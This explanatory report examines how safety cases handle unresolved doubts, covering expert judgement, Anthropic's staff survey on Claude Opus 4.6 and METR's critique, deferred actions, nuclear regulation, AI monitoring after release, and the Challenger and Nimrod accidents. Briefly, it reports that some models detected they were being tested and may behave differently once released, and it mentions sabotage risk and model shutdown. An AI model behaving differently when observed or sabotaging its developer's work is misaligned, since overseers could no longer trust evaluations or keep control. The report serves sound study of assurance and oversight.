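Experts who share the same information are likely to make errors in the same direction. If all the senior engineers formed their opinion by reading the results of 200 successful tests, none of which involved a partial blockage, they may all overestimate how well the alarm works. Their agreement would reflect what they had read. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether this has happened, and Rae and Alexander warn that trying to correct for a suspected bias can easily make the error larger. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it shows that an outsider shouldn't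 be confident in any of the answers.

Letting the experts talk to each other might help if one of them knows something the others don't, for example that the test clamp never closed partway. But groups tend to settle on the majority view or the view of whoever sounds most confident. Rae and Alexander recommend that experts share the information behind their estimates as well as the numbers, that the group make sure it hears minority views, and that everyone can revise their answer afterwards.

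More elaborate procedures have not clearly done better. In the Classical Method, organizers test the experts on questions whose answers the organizers already know, then give more weight to those who did well. Critics object that these tests mostly measure how well someone expresses uncertainty, which a person could do well while knowing little about the real question. Roger Cooke, who developed the method, replies that the tests are meant to measure this skill. Rae and Alexander, writing 25 years into the argument, found no evidence that any complicated way of combining risk estimates was more accurate than a simple one. They mention more than 30 papers on shipping accidents that fed expert opinions into a Bayesian belief network, a type of probability model. Most of the papers suggested that this was more objective, but none showed that it was more accurate.

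Barrett and colleagues propose a different procedure for frontier AI, developed for their argument about cyberattacks. It is based on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and revise their own over several rounds. In their version, large language models replace the experts. Outsiders find it hard to trust probabilities that a developer's staff reached by private reasoning, but they could rerun a procedure that consists entirely of language models and read the reasoning it generates. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the idea deserves further investigation.

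Using a panel of language models would make the numbers easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers would then be as useless as it was for the two optimistic engineers. A language model also can't supply the result of a test that nobody has run.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident the experts would need to be to reach 95% confidence in a small fragment of their safety case. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent and equally probable, the probability p of each must satisfy p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, which adds up the doubts instead, gives the same figure, since 5% divided among seven components is about 0.7% each. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very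 hard to justify 99.3% confidence in a judgement about an uncertain future event, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven components.

### Anthropic's staff survey

AI developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take stronger precautions. One threshold at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the ability to do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers working remotely. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company had to decide whether the model had reached this threshold. Like the pump engineers, it had a serious doubt on record that tests could no longer resolve, although its *System Card* (2026) for the model is not an assurance case with a list of defeaters.

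The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they were no longer useful for ruling out that it had reached the threshold. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic's threshold for that test was a speedup of 300 times, which it equated with 40 hours of work by a human expert.

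Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It explained that several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

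Anthropic had some good reasons for asking its staff. It argued that observing how a model affects real research could prove more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. The respondents had experience of that research, and Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles, whereas its previous surveys had covered only heavy users. Respondents also gave reasons for their views, reporting that the model struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work, keep track of large codebases and change course when it received new information. These remarks are probably more valuable than the vote, because someone else could test them.

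METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, criticized the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review examines a later document in which Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. Sixteen such answers can't support a claim that something is very unlikely, let alone the 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues calculated.

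METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and it put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so METR thought it was inaccurate to report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It expected Anthropic to correct this.

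All 16 respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, so their judgements may not have been independent. In comments that the newsletter thezvi reprinted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to the potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure, although he did not expect the model to be dangerous. A larger sample, which METR recommended, would reduce random error but wouldn't remove a bias that most of the staff shared. METR's experience with trials of AI and programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. Respondents estimated that the model increased their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%, though some of this variation may reflect their different jobs.

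METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The doubt about Opus 4.6 was therefore probably false, but the survey was a poor reason for closing it. METR suggested that future surveys use more neutral wording, describe how long each respondent had worked with the model, and either offer an answer such as "less than 1%" or let people enter any percentage.

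Anthropic didn't rely on the survey alone either. It called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Its policy required such a report only for models that had reached the threshold. But when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write one for every more capable model, so that compliance with the policy wouldn't depend on subjective assessments like this one. When expert judgement can't settle a doubt, it is sensible to take a precaution that would be needed if the doubt were true, as Anthropic did here.

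Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that by the summer the company had newer models and had changed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. The 16 employees may still have been right in February, since they were judging a weaker model against a different threshold. But their answers covered only the next three months, which had passed by July.

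## Can a promise of future work close a doubt?

Suppose the pump engineers run out of time before the launch, so they answer the reviewer's doubt with "we will test partial blockages next quarter" and mark the doubt as closed. The promised test is a deferred action, which is work that someone promises for later but cites now as the answer to a doubt. The engineers may be sincere and may have chosen the right test, but they haven't run it, so they still don't know whether the alarm detects partial blockages.

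### Why a planned test is not evidence

A deferred action describes a way to find out whether a doubt is true, and the doubt may turn out to be true. Diemert and colleagues point out that reports from field trials can make a doubt more credible, for instance if the software misbehaves as feared.

Probability theory gives a more precise reason why a promise can't count as evidence. If C is the claim that the alarm detects partial blockages, then:

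P(C) = P(pass) × P(C | pass) + P(fail) × P(C | fail)

Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that C is true and an 80% chance that the pump will pass the test. A pass would raise their confidence in C to 98%, and a failure would lower it to 8%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 8% = 80%, the same as their current confidence. Scheduling the test therefore shouldn't make them more confident. If they treat the doubt as closed, they are assuming that the pump will pass.

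Assurance 2.0 is equally strict on paper. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a claim stays unsupported if an investigation of the doubt neither confirms nor refutes it, and an investigation that hasn't started can't do better than that. The engineers can only get round this by choosing a label that the software accepts without checking, such as "addressed". The doubt then drops off the list of open problems, and the promised test has to compete for time with work that still looks urgent. (Something similar happened to the action items on the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals.)

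### Why projects defer anyway

An assurance case describes what its authors know on a particular day, such as the day they send it to a certification authority, so it can't include evidence that will only come from later use in the field. This is a serious problem for AI systems. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently once released.

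Other evidence could exist already, but the team hasn't done the work to get it. No company can investigate every doubt at once, and Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much each would weaken the argument, how likely it is to be true, and how much effort it would take to resolve. This is sensible, although a serious doubt that would take a year to investigate could keep slipping down the list.

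The promised date is also a forecast, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Barrett and colleagues include this "planning fallacy" in their checklist of defeaters. In their example, a team talks to safety engineers at another company and then doubles its estimate of the time needed to validate a scoring rule.

Readers of a safety case need to know whether the deferred evidence could be gathered before release. If it can't be, the only choices are to release with the doubt or not release at all. The pump engineers can also delay the launch and run the tests.

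### How to show that evidence is missing

Diemert and colleagues propose a way to include missing evidence in a case while making clear that it is missing. The case's writers start with a doubt and list the evidence that would help to resolve it, marking any they don't have yet as "UNA" for unavailable. They then write one or more inference rules. Each rule states how confident a reader can be that the doubt is resolved, given a particular combination of evidence. The confidence levels are unknown, low, moderate and high, and the writers should explain why they chose the level in each rule.

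Their simplest example is software that sorts a list, and the doubt is that it contains a defect. Engineers have inspected the code and run unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, and both have the status "OK". They would also like a formal proof that the code is correct, but they don't have one, so its status is "UNA". Under one inference rule, inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence. They can't give high confidence, because the software might still fail on a list that nobody tried. Under another rule, the proof would increase confidence. For now, only the first rule applies, so the doubt counts as addressed "with moderate confidence".

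If the authors had written "formal proof to follow" and closed the doubt, they would have disclosed the same missing proof, but not how much it mattered. The inference rule shows how much it matters, as long as nobody shortens the result to "addressed" when summarizing the case for a manager. The rule doesn't determine whether moderate confidence is enough, because that depends on the software's use: sorting drug doses requires more confidence than sorting songs.

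The same researchers also apply the method to air traffic control, drawing on Raytheon Canada's safety case for a system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation service. Controllers assign each aircraft a code that the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could show a controller the wrong aircraft's altitude. The claim is that codes are unique over some tolerable number of seconds, and one doubt is that an aircraft might arrive from another airspace with a code that is already in use.

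The answer to this doubt is that the system will detect the duplicate and someone will resolve it in time. The authors support the claim about detection with software tests, simulations and historical data, but the simulations may have covered too few situations. It would help to have evidence that the simulation scripts come from real operations and that they cover the hazardous scenarios the engineers have identified. The authors have marked the evidence of hazard coverage as unavailable. Under their inference rules, confidence that the simulations were broad enough is at best low without it and high with it.

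This low confidence then passes up the tree. If the simulations may be too narrow, there isn't enough confidence that the system detects duplicates in time, so the original doubt can't be eliminated with high confidence. One missing analysis several levels down therefore affects the conclusion, which wouldn't happen if the doubt about the simulations were simply labelled "closed".

The method's confidence levels are engineering judgements, with the problems that involves. Diemert and colleagues leave open how to combine different levels and how much residual doubt a rule can tolerate. The pattern also doesn't require anyone to say who will produce the missing evidence or by when, so evidence could stay "unavailable" for the life of the system.

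### What a deferral needs

To keep a deferred doubt from being treated as closed, the record needs an owner, a due date, the result that would count against the claim, a limit on use until the result arrives, and a rule that reopens the doubt if the date passes. The pump engineers' promise includes none of these.

| What the record needs | "We will test partial blockages next quarter" | A better version |
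|---|---|---|
| Owner | "We" | The head of alarm testing, by name |
| Date | "Next quarter", which will still be true next quarter | 30 June |
| Result that would count against the claim | None | The alarm stays silent in any test where the line is at least 40% blocked |
| Limit on use | None, as the pump is on sale | Only wards where nurses check each line at fixed intervals |
| If the date passes | Nothing happens | The software marks the doubt as active, and the company stops shipping pumps |

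The engineers should state in advance what would count as a bad result, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. If the alarm stays silent in three tests out of 50, someone will probably suggest that the clamp was faulty. The doubt should reopen automatically, because the people who would otherwise have to remember to reopen it are the ones behind schedule. Gohar and colleagues also include triggers for re-evaluation in their standard form.

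The limit on use matters most because it is the only condition that protects patients if the reviewer turns out to be right. The others only stop people from forgetting the doubt. The limit also narrows what the engineers are claiming. They can't yet show that the pump sounds an alarm whenever the line is blocked, but they may be able to show that it is safe on wards where nurses check the lines. That claim needs its own evidence, for example that nurses do carry out the checks and can see a partial blockage. If the engineers can't find a limit that would work, the company should wait for the tests.

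### How the British nuclear regulator does it

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) routinely deals with unfinished work because it can assess a reactor design years before anyone builds it. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) describes a three-step assessment that takes about four years. The applicant is normally the company selling the reactor. Towards the end, ONR separates the problems that block construction, called GDA issues, from those it will pass on to the future operator, called Assessment Findings.

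A GDA issue is a problem that ONR considers significant but resolvable. If any remain at the end of the assessment, the applicant can get only an interim confirmation of its design, and only if it has credible plans, with timescales, for resolving each one. ONR then assesses the new work in the same depth as the rest of the design. But it won't consider letting safety-related construction start until the applicant has resolved the issues. If ONR finds an unacceptable shortfall, it doesn't issue even the interim confirmation.

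ONR uses an Assessment Finding when it thinks the case is good enough for a generic design but will need more evidence later. There must also be a reason the evidence has to wait. For instance, it may depend on the site or on choices only the operator can make, or the plant may need to be partly built first. The operator must resolve these findings during detailed design, construction or commissioning, and ONR monitors this as part of its normal oversight.

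By these criteria, the pump doubt would be a GDA issue, because the engineers could test partial blockages on a bench now, without waiting for a particular hospital. A doubt about how nurses in a particular hospital set up the lines might qualify as an Assessment Finding, but only if the rest of the case were already good enough.

ONR's system also handles delays well. A GDA issue stays open until ONR accepts the answer, so no one has to remember to reopen it, and an applicant that does nothing doesn't get permission to build. With the pump, if no one does the promised work, the doubt stays closed and the product stays on sale. Under ONR's rules, delay may also lead to further assessment, because standards and the design may change in the meantime. Even a full confirmation is valid for only ten years, and ONR will reconsider it sooner if new information affects the basis for its decision.

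This depends on ONR's power to withhold permission. The assessment is voluntary and its results aren't legally binding, but anyone who wants to build a reactor needs a site licence, whose conditions require ONR's permission before safety-related construction begins. A company that writes and approves its own safety case would have to impose similar limits on itself.

Assessment Findings are more easily neglected because they pass to an organization that may have had no part in the original discussion. The Environment Agency assesses the environmental side of reactor designs. One of its findings, in *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design AR01*, requires the future site operator to develop arrangements for managing commitments, assumptions and other Assessment Findings. The wording identifies an owner by role but includes no date or test of whether the arrangements are good enough. Late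 answers can also be expensive. ONR wants to influence designers early because designs are easier to change before construction begins, and an operator who gets a bad result halfway through construction will have strong reasons to dispute it.

### Monitoring AI systems after release

AI developers can defer a doubt by promising to watch for problems once people are using the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes such a promise in a template for arguing that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Developers can test whether a model helps with familiar attacks, but it is hard to test for attacks nobody has thought of. Developers using the template are therefore asked for evidence that they will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if they find any, and quickly take the model offline in an emergency.

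This is better than the pump engineers' promise, because an outsider can inspect a monitoring system and rehearse an emergency shutdown before release. Monitoring can also detect what earlier tests can't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can flag suspicious requests and keep logs that show how often incidents occur. Rao and colleagues add that monitoring can show whether a system still works as intended in real use and whether it has unexpected effects in new settings. If the doubt is that a chatbot will flatter its users or make false claims, monitoring may well be the best way to find out, and the developer can usually correct the model before it does much damage.

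To answer a doubt about serious harm, however, the developer must notice the problem in time and then act on it. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters here: harm could occur faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own products. They leave both for a complete safety case to address. That is reasonable in a template, but a developer who copied this part unchanged would be relying on an argument with two unanswered doubts.

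Barrett and colleagues show how demanding the full argument would be. In their hypothetical version, the developer detects every new type of attack within a day and takes the model offline within a week. They note that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. Staff might also ignore the emergency protocol under pressure, even if it worked in a test. They assign probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. If the stages are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%. After including the assumptions behind each stage, Barrett and colleagues get 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly confidence falls when a rebuttal depends on several things going right.

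A week might also be too long. The hypothetical case claims that a new type of attack wouldn't cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no new type of attack has done so in the past. But the original doubt was about attacks that don't resemble past ones. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their example is a strong argument, and they identify a more general problem with monitoring. Developers use it because they can't foresee some harms, but if it is imperfect, they have to assess the remaining risk, which requires knowing what those harms are. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand attacks that nobody predicted.

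Monitoring is also less mature in practice than safety cases might suggest. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with people who build, use and evaluate AI systems. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to measure, or, as one put it, "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Companies may not know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users grows. Competitive pressure and cost also discourage thorough monitoring.

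Even perfect monitoring can't undo harm that has already happened. If a pump stays silent and a patient dies, the hospital can report it and the manufacturer can recall the other pumps, which protects later patients but not the first one. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable answer to a doubt when the first failure is likely to be small, but a poor one when it could be catastrophic. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing a model to a few users first, although one malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

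Some releases can't be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and run it privately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly, and safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight, because the developer can't take the model offline.

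*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself develops open models, reaches a similar conclusion. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model can't see how people use it, and that a fix helps only the users who install it. Publishing the weights helps by letting many more outsiders look for flaws, but the developer can't withdraw the copies if they find one. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to set more cautious capability limits before release than developers who keep control of their models do.

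## What happened when doubts were closed on weak grounds in the Challenger and Nimrod programmes?

The closest things to defeaters in the American space shuttle programme and Britain's Nimrod programme were NASA's problem tracking system and the Nimrod hazard log. In both, engineers recorded something that might destroy the vehicle, and managers later had to decide whether they could stop treating it as a problem. These decisions are unusually well documented because official inquiries examined them after fatal accidents.

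Closing doubts on weak grounds was only one cause of each accident. The shuttle's boosters had a badly designed joint, and Challenger launched in unusual cold. The Nimrod had design flaws dating back to 1969, and the people responsible for the aircraft were under heavy pressure to cut costs. The inquiries also covered only programmes that had suffered a disaster, so they can't show how often people close a doubt on weak grounds and no accident follows.

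### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments connected by field joints. Two rubber O-rings sealed each field joint, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup if the primary failed. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Putty shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel.

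In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem back to 1977. That year Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, filled a casing with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although its analysis had predicted that the joint would close. An open joint squeezes the O-rings less, so the backup O-ring might not work. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no tests to check.

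Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

In 1980 a committee reviewing the whole shuttle asked NASA for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings over a range of temperatures. NASA replied that existing tests and others already under way met the intent of this request. It added that its specialists had reviewed the joint and found the safety factors adequate, and that completed and scheduled tests were enough to verify it. The reply therefore relied on completed tests, specialists' opinion and tests not yet finished. The committee judged the booster's certification satisfactory.

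Two years later, new tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the pressure in the booster reached 40% of its expected maximum. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so the programme needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed it in March 1983. He told the Commission he did so because of the 1980 review. The waiver therefore relied on an answer that was already weak in 1980, and Marshall had since changed its mind about the backup seal.

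Many managers also still believed the secondary O-ring would work as a backup. Several told the Commission they had expected it to work except in rare cases where the parts fitted together badly. The official list of critical parts didn't say the risk was limited to those cases, so anyone reading it would have thought NASA had stopped counting on the second seal.

### Why Marshall decided that erosion was no constraint

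Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, removing 0.053 inch of rubber. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center didn't enter the damage in its tracking system. Marshall opened a record only after a flight in February 1984, when gas had eroded the primary O-rings in two joints.

On 8 March 1984, someone at Marshall added an entry accepting that erosion might happen again. Thiokol had calculated that the gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory, an O-ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still held 3,000 pounds per square inch. The writer concluded that "this is not a constraint to future launches."

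This was a weak reason to keep flying, though much better than a bare assertion because other engineers could check the calculation and the test. The laboratory result exceeded the calculated maximum by only 0.005 inch, or about 6%. The calculation also assumed that the primary O-ring had sealed, as Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, later explained to the Commission. If it hadn't sealed, gas would flow past it for longer and remove more rubber. The 0.090 inch limit was therefore an estimate of how far a working seal might erode, but engineers needed to know whether the seal would work.

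Engineers had already raised some of these problems. Eight days before the entry, Keith Coates at Marshall wrote that Thiokol hadn't dealt with how well an O-ring would seal after losing 0.065 inch. He also noted that Ray disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint moved, and he called Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem "very weak". The laboratory test at least partly answered his first objection, but it didn't settle the dispute about the joint's movement. That dispute eventually went to an outside "referee" for more testing, who hadn't finished when Challenger launched.

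George Morefield, the chief engineer at another contractor, pointed out on 9 March that a jet of gas burning through the primary O-ring would strike the secondary one in the same way. He had worked with similar joints on the Titan rocket and thought the shuttle's were more likely to fail. He recommended a panel to study whether the joints needed putty. Miller, who had signed Ray's memos, separately warned that missing putty could lead to both O-rings burning.

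NASA headquarters approved the next flight on 30 March, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In Assurance 2.0 terms, NASA had accepted a residual doubt, even though Marshall had classified a leak in this joint as a failure that could kill the crew.

### An action item that took sixteen months

NASA headquarters responded to the erosion on 5 April 1984, the day before the shuttle flew again. Its deputy administrator, Hans Mark, directed Mulloy to conduct a formal review of how the joints sealed. Marshall passed the work to Thiokol and asked it to find the cause of the erosion, decide whether it was acceptable and propose any necessary changes.

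Thiokol replied on 4 May with a plan for investigating the joint, which the Commission called "merely a proposal". The full answer was due on 30 May 1984, but Thiokol delivered it on 19 August 1985. In the meantime, the shuttle flew nine times, and on seven of those flights hot gas reached at least one O-ring in the boosters, according to the Commission's list of anomalies.

The action item had an owner and a due date, which many deferred actions lack. But NASA did not limit flights while the item was open, and nothing happened when the date passed. Thiokol could be late without delaying a launch, so the work moved slowly. In March 1985, Marshall staff were complaining that Thiokol had still done nothing about a December 1983 request for data on the putty.

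The missing answer became more important that winter. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature of any launch so far. Hot gas blew past the primary O-ring in two field joints, and in one of them the secondary O-ring showed signs of heat for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, recalled that the grease between the seals had turned "jet black".

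Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made this leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable", and it listed "accept risk" as the resolution of one concern about gas getting past the seal. When NASA headquarters reviewed the next launch two weeks later, the briefing didn't mention temperature. It called the erosion acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped relying on that redundancy in 1982.

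Thiokol then ran a simple test of how cold affected the rubber. Its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart roughly as a joint would open, and checked whether the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. This test addressed the real doubt much more directly than the 1984 laboratory result, because it showed whether a seal would close in the first place. The Commission gives a temperature of 31°F for Challenger's launch.

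On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, objecting to how the company was handling the problem. He said the "mistakenly accepted position" had been "to fly without fear of failure and to run a series of design evaluations". By his account, Thiokol and NASA were treating work that might someday fix the joint as a reason not to worry about it now. He feared that a failure of the same kind in a field joint would kill the crew.

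Thiokol gave its full answer, which was overdue, in a briefing at NASA headquarters in August. It called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and urged faster work on the erosion, but concluded that the shuttle could safely keep flying if each joint passed a leak test, was clean and squeezed its O-rings tightly enough. Thiokol thus confirmed that the doubt was serious but left the repair for later. None of the conclusions or recommendations that the Commission reproduces mentions temperature.

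### How NASA waived its own launch constraint

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary O-ring had held but had also lost some rubber. In response, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, then waived it for every remaining flight, including Challenger's last.

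Marshall's 1980 rules allowed a constraint to be removed only if engineers fixed the cause or showed why the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a much easier test to the Commission, in which managers looked at whether the latest damage was within their "experience base" and whether their earlier analysis still held. At the Commission's last hearing, on 2 May 1986, he said that flights had gone ahead with an acknowledged chance that the damage would recur.

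An expected recurrence was a reason not to launch under the 1980 rules, but it could be a reason to go ahead under the test Mulloy described, because each damaged O-ring that didn't destroy a shuttle became part of the experience. When Mulloy said managers had to "address" a constraint, Rogers asked whether he meant "think about it". Mulloy replied that he meant presenting the data.

Mulloy did have data. After assembling a joint, technicians checked it by pumping air between the two O-rings. Tests suggested that putty could block a leak during a check at 100 pounds per square inch, which would explain how a primary O-ring that couldn't seal had passed the check. Marshall therefore raised the pressure for the nozzle joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers also ran a new analysis of how much a secondary O-ring could erode when the primary one failed, and Mulloy said its results matched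 the damage from the April flight.

However, the air from the stronger leak check blew holes through the putty, and those holes directed jets of hot gas at the O-rings. After Marshall raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200, it reached 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both agreed they had known about this effect. The check may have caught some faulty O-rings, but it also made erosion of the good ones more likely.

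Mulloy's constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why he hadn't placed one on the field joints too, since damage to the nozzle joint had just shown that the analysis behind both was unreliable. Mulloy said that the damaged secondary O-ring was a new and more serious event, whereas the primary O-rings in field joints had eroded but still sealed, and that field joints were already getting the stronger leak check. But in January, soot had blown past a primary O-ring in a field joint and heat had reached the secondary one, and it was a field joint that later failed on Challenger.

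### Closed five days before the accident

On 10 December 1985, Thiokol wrote to Marshall proposing that it stop tracking the O-ring problem. Russell said Marshall had asked for the letter. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor project under him, testified that they rejected the proposal because nobody had solved the problem.

Even so, on 23 January 1986, the staff who ran the tracking system recorded the problem as closed. They cited a Thiokol report from August 1985 on improvements to the seals, and a letter from Thiokol giving a "rationale for closure of the O-ring erosion problems". They made the same entry in the records for the nozzle and field joints. Mulloy told the Commission that this was a mistake, and that his staff had been reviewing Thiokol's proposal when the people running the system entered it as though he had accepted it.

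Two references to technical documents make an entry look well supported, but both came from the company that had built the joint, and one existed to argue for closing the problem. NASA hadn't redesigned the joint. The shuttle's previous flight had launched on 12 January, and gas damaged or leaked past O-rings in three of its booster joints. (Engineers may not have inspected them all by 23 January.)

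Before each launch, quality staff normally warned managers about any open problem, and someone in Wear's office had to initial the record to confirm that they had dealt with it. Because the mistake made the O-ring problem appear closed, nobody gave this warning or initialled the record before Challenger's launch. Mulloy and Wear still maintained that the constraint had been in force and that Mulloy had waived it.

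The correct label probably would not have saved Challenger. Marshall had waived the constraint for six flights since July, and a seventh waiver would probably have been routine. NASA's higher management apparently didn't know about the constraint, although the rules required Marshall to report it. The entry of 23 January removed one last prompt to think about the problem, but earlier decisions had made that prompt easy to ignore.

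### The Nimrod hazard log

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment that was supposed to stay dry. A duct carrying very hot air then ignited the fuel. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he noted that the crew couldn't reach this part of the aircraft and that it had no automatic fire suppression.

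Manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. From 2001 to 2005, three organizations worked on a safety case that should have identified the danger of combining these changes. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence project team that managed the Nimrod fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

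BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the unfinished hazards, BAE Systems offered only a vague recommendation for "further work".

H73 was left open rather than closed on weak grounds, and the log would have served its purpose if everyone had treated the hazard as unresolved. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task properly, and that it deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The representatives of the project team and QinetiQ left with "a false sense of security", and both organizations signed off the work.

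The closure rested on an assertion at a meeting, which the project team could have found to be false by reading the reports BAE Systems had given it. The team hadn't read them carefully, and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision. Haddon-Cave judged that the team had "outsourced its thinking".

### How a catastrophic fire became "Tolerable"

The project team then had to "sentence" the outstanding hazards, that is, decide the status of each one. It sentenced H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that the team had dealt with the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

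Air Commodore George Baber had led the project team as a group captain. According to Army Technology, a defence news site, he later said that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the dry compartment as "improbable", and that it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action. He blamed a fundamental design flaw that put the fuel couplings and the hot-air pipe in the same compartment.

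The argument depended mostly on the word "improbable". A fire there would clearly have serious consequences, so the risk could be tolerable only if a fire was extremely unlikely. Rae and Alexander found that experts have little advantage over anybody else in making this sort of estimate. To do better, the team would have needed records of how often fuel leaked and ducts failed. But in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave criticizes the Nimrod's managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures.

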